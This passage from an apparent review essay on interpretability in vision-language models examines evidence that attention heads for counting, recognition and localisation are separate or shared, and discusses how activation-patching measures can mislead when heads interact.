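In the LLaVA models, recognition and localisation shared two of their top 10 heads, and in InternVL3.5 they shared one. The two tasks shared 15 to 20 of their top 50 heads, compared with about two expected by chance. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the heads for the two tasks "largely distinct". But 20 out of 50 is 40% of each list, and Che and colleagues treat an overlap of roughly that size as evidence of shared machinery. Either description can be right, depending on how much overlap the reader expected.

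The ablations are more informative. Removing the recognition heads badly damaged localisation, even though the two tasks shared few of their most important heads. This fits a model that identifies the object before working out where it is. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured only localisation in this test, so we don't know whether removing the localisation heads would leave recognition intact. Counting also requires recognition, so removing the recognition heads should damage it too. Their method could test this by asking the model for a count instead of a box, but it would need new photographs, because each of theirs contains only one object of the kind in question.

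In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each head to tell which of eight abilities a question requires. One ability, "high-level visual reception", includes recognising objects. Another, "math reasoning", combines counting with arithmetic and comparison. For each of these two abilities, about 2% of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave over 90% accuracy. The maps of useful heads for different abilities correlated only weakly, and 18% of the identified heads served more than one ability.

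These probes may be detecting the type of answer. They use a head's output on the key words of the model's answer, and answers to maths questions are often numbers. A head that responds differently to "3" and "dog" would look like a maths head even if it did no maths.

Jiang and colleagues also suppressed the heads they had found, testing the maths heads on CLEVR-Math (arithmetic about simple scenes) and the recognition heads on OK-VQA (general questions about photographs).

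| Model | CLEVR-Math, maths heads suppressed | OK-VQA, recognition heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% → 0% | 54% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70% → 59% | 55% → 55% |
| InternVL3-2B | 20% → 29% | 46% → 44% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93% → 13% | 51% → 53% |

The results vary widely between models, and suppressing recognition heads had a large effect in only one of these four, which is surprising if those heads do the recognising. The table also lacks the crossed conditions that a double dissociation requires. Jiang and colleagues report that visual abilities stayed largely intact without the maths heads. This gives some support to the idea of separate parts, but the category "maths heads" covers far more than counting.

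### Training on counting, or on colour and shape

If counting shares heads with other kinds of visual reasoning, training a model to count might improve them too. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 images of dots and polygons and tested it on three general benchmarks: MMMU (exam-style questions), MathVista (visual mathematics) and RealWorldQA (everyday photographs). As a control, they trained the same model to name the colour or shape of a single polygon. The table gives the change in percentage points. The second row is calculated from their results for each part of the method.

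| Training | MMMU | MathVista | RealWorldQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, full method | +1.44 | +1.00 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Counting, fine-tuning only | +1.11 | +0.80 | +1.18 | +1.03 |
| Colour and shape, fine-tuning only | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Colour and shape, with attention training | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Che and colleagues conclude that training on counting improves visual reasoning because it trains shared circuits, while recognition relies on perception and doesn't transfer. Counting training also helped Qwen3-VL-8B (by 1.93 points on average) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (by 0.93), so the result is less likely to be a fluke. They ran the colour and shape control only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

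Both kinds of training reportedly used the same pipeline, but the details differ quite a lot. Both used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on their rank. The counting runs used rank 64 on the attention layers only. The control used rank 16 on all linear layers, 4,960 images instead of 8,000, and a different learning-rate schedule. The full counting method also directs attention towards the objects and sharpens selected heads, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows with fine-tuning only, where the gap is about 1.4 points instead of 1.9.

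The control task may also have been too easy to teach the model much. Shape accuracy rose from 78.1% to 99.8%, and accuracy on diamonds rose from 0% to 100%, perhaps because the model had been calling them squares. The eight shapes were equally common, so diamonds account for 12.5 points of the 21.7-point rise. Counting left more room to improve, since accuracy started at 76% on dots and 54% on polygons.

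The control images also have only one polygon, while most of the counting images have several, so the benefit might come from practice at keeping objects apart rather than at counting. A better control would use the counting images but ask which shape is the most common, or what colour the triangle is. Che and colleagues also don't report how much of the gain came from benchmark questions that involve counting.

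Even a perfectly matched control of this kind wouldn't compare counting with classification, because naming a polygon's colour doesn't require the model to group many different-looking animals under one word, as recognising a dog does. The head lists have the same limitation, since their recognition tasks also tested colour and shape.

### Setting "what" against "how many"

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests object and relational matching within the same prompt, because separate tasks usually differ in their images, wording and difficulty, and any of these can change which heads matter. The model is given two sample images labelled with a nonsense word such as "XXX" and has to say which of two further images is also an XXX. The samples might both have a small-large-small pattern, one made of circles and the other of triangles. The relational match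 repeats the pattern with new objects, while the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, chose the relational match 99.7% of the time. To find the heads responsible, Minegishi and colleagues ran each trial twice, first with the relational match as Image A and then as Image B. They copied one head's output at the answer position from the second run into the first. A head supports the relational answer if this copying moves the model away from the relational match, and supports the object answer if it moves the model towards the relational match.

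Two heads stood out in the 30-layer network. L12H11, in the middle, supports the object match, and L28H12, near the end, supports the relational match. Patching L28H12 lowered the log-odds of the relational answer by 1.02, which cuts the odds to roughly a third of their original value. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest relational head was L20H24, which isn't among the top 20 counting heads in Che and colleagues' ranking by importance.

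Minegishi and colleagues describe two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations. The ablations don't fit this perfectly. Removing the three strongest relational heads reduced relational answers from 100% to 50%, which is chance. If an object circuit had been competing with these heads, the model should have started choosing the object match, pushing the figure towards zero. Perhaps these heads, or at least L28H12, pass on the chosen letter, A or B, after other parts of the model have made the comparison. Patching would also identify such a head, because the correct letter differs between the two runs.

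When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it scored 100% again, even without the three heads. A list of counting heads found with the prompt "answer with a number only" might likewise be a poor guide to how a model counts step by step.

The same design could compare number with kind. Minegishi and colleagues ran a set of trials for this comparison but did not patch any heads on them. The samples share only their number, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. The options are three green circles, which match in number, and five red squares, which match in appearance. InternVL3-38B chose the matching number 98.4% of the time and InternVL3-8B only 25.8%. Gemma-4-26B chose it 57.0% of the time, not much better than guessing.

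The missing step is to run the patching on a model that does well, such as InternVL3-38B. The samples could be photographs of three dogs and three cats, with three birds and five dogs as the options, so that the task involves real classification. Some heads might then push the model towards "three" and others towards "dogs", with the same images and wording. The animals' sizes would have to vary to rule out covered area as a cue. Testing each head on an unrelated A-or-B question would also help weed out heads that only pass on the letter.

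### Backup heads and interactions

All of these rankings test one head at a time, which can mislead when heads depend on each other. Suppose two heads both carry the count and either is enough for the right answer. Removing one from a working model doesn't change the answer, so a removal test makes both heads look useless. Yet both look essential in a test that starts with the two heads missing, because restoring either one brings back the right answer.

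Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this problem affects activation patching in general. They distinguish two measurements. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from corrupting one component in a working run. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the benefit from restoring one component in a corrupted run. They differ by an interaction term:

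$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

If a right answer scores 1, NIE is 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1 for the two redundant heads. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either lowers the score by 1 and restoring either alone doesn't raise it, so NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is +1.

This happens in GPT-2 small, an early language model with a well-studied circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One head, L9H9, helps to copy the name "Mary" into the answer. It ranks first in the model by PIE, at 2.575, but twelfth by NIE, at 0.294. Heads that detect the repeated name look important by NIE but nearly useless by PIE, because they work only when the heads they feed are also working. Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

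The studies of vision-language models use different measurements. Che and colleagues and Minegishi and colleagues put activations from a different image into a working run, which gives an NIE. Schaumlöffel and colleagues restore activations from the original image to the run without the object, which gives a PIE. The first approach can miss counting heads if other heads can replace them, and the second can miss recognition or localisation heads that work only in combination with others. This makes it risky to compare the size of the overlaps across these papers, which also use different models and tasks.

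The problem is smaller when the two inputs are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, C$$

where $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output changes between the inputs, $\delta_B$ is the same for everything that bypasses the component, and $C$ measures how sharply the rest of the network's response curves. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the NIE and PIE rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. The dot pairs are similar in this sense, since they have the same layout and differ by a few dots, so the search that found the 43 heads may be fairly safe. The comparison between tasks is more exposed. It replaces a head's output with an average, which may be far from the head's normal output, and it still leaves every backup head in place.

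Testing groups of heads would help. For two heads $A$ and $B$, the damage from removing both is

$$\text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

where xINT is positive if each head matters more once the other is gone. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a backup head called L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the removal of the main name-copying heads. But group results can be strange too. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68, because without the circuit the remaining heads push towards the wrong name.

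Che and colleagues acknowledge that backup heads make it intractable to isolate a complete circuit, and they aim only to find the most influential heads. They don't report how removing all 43 heads at once affects counting, or whether the model could still name the objects in an image. It would be sensible to start by removing L26H24, L26H25 and L26H26 together, since the HeadLens reading for each gives the right number more than half the time and one head may partly compensate for the loss of another.
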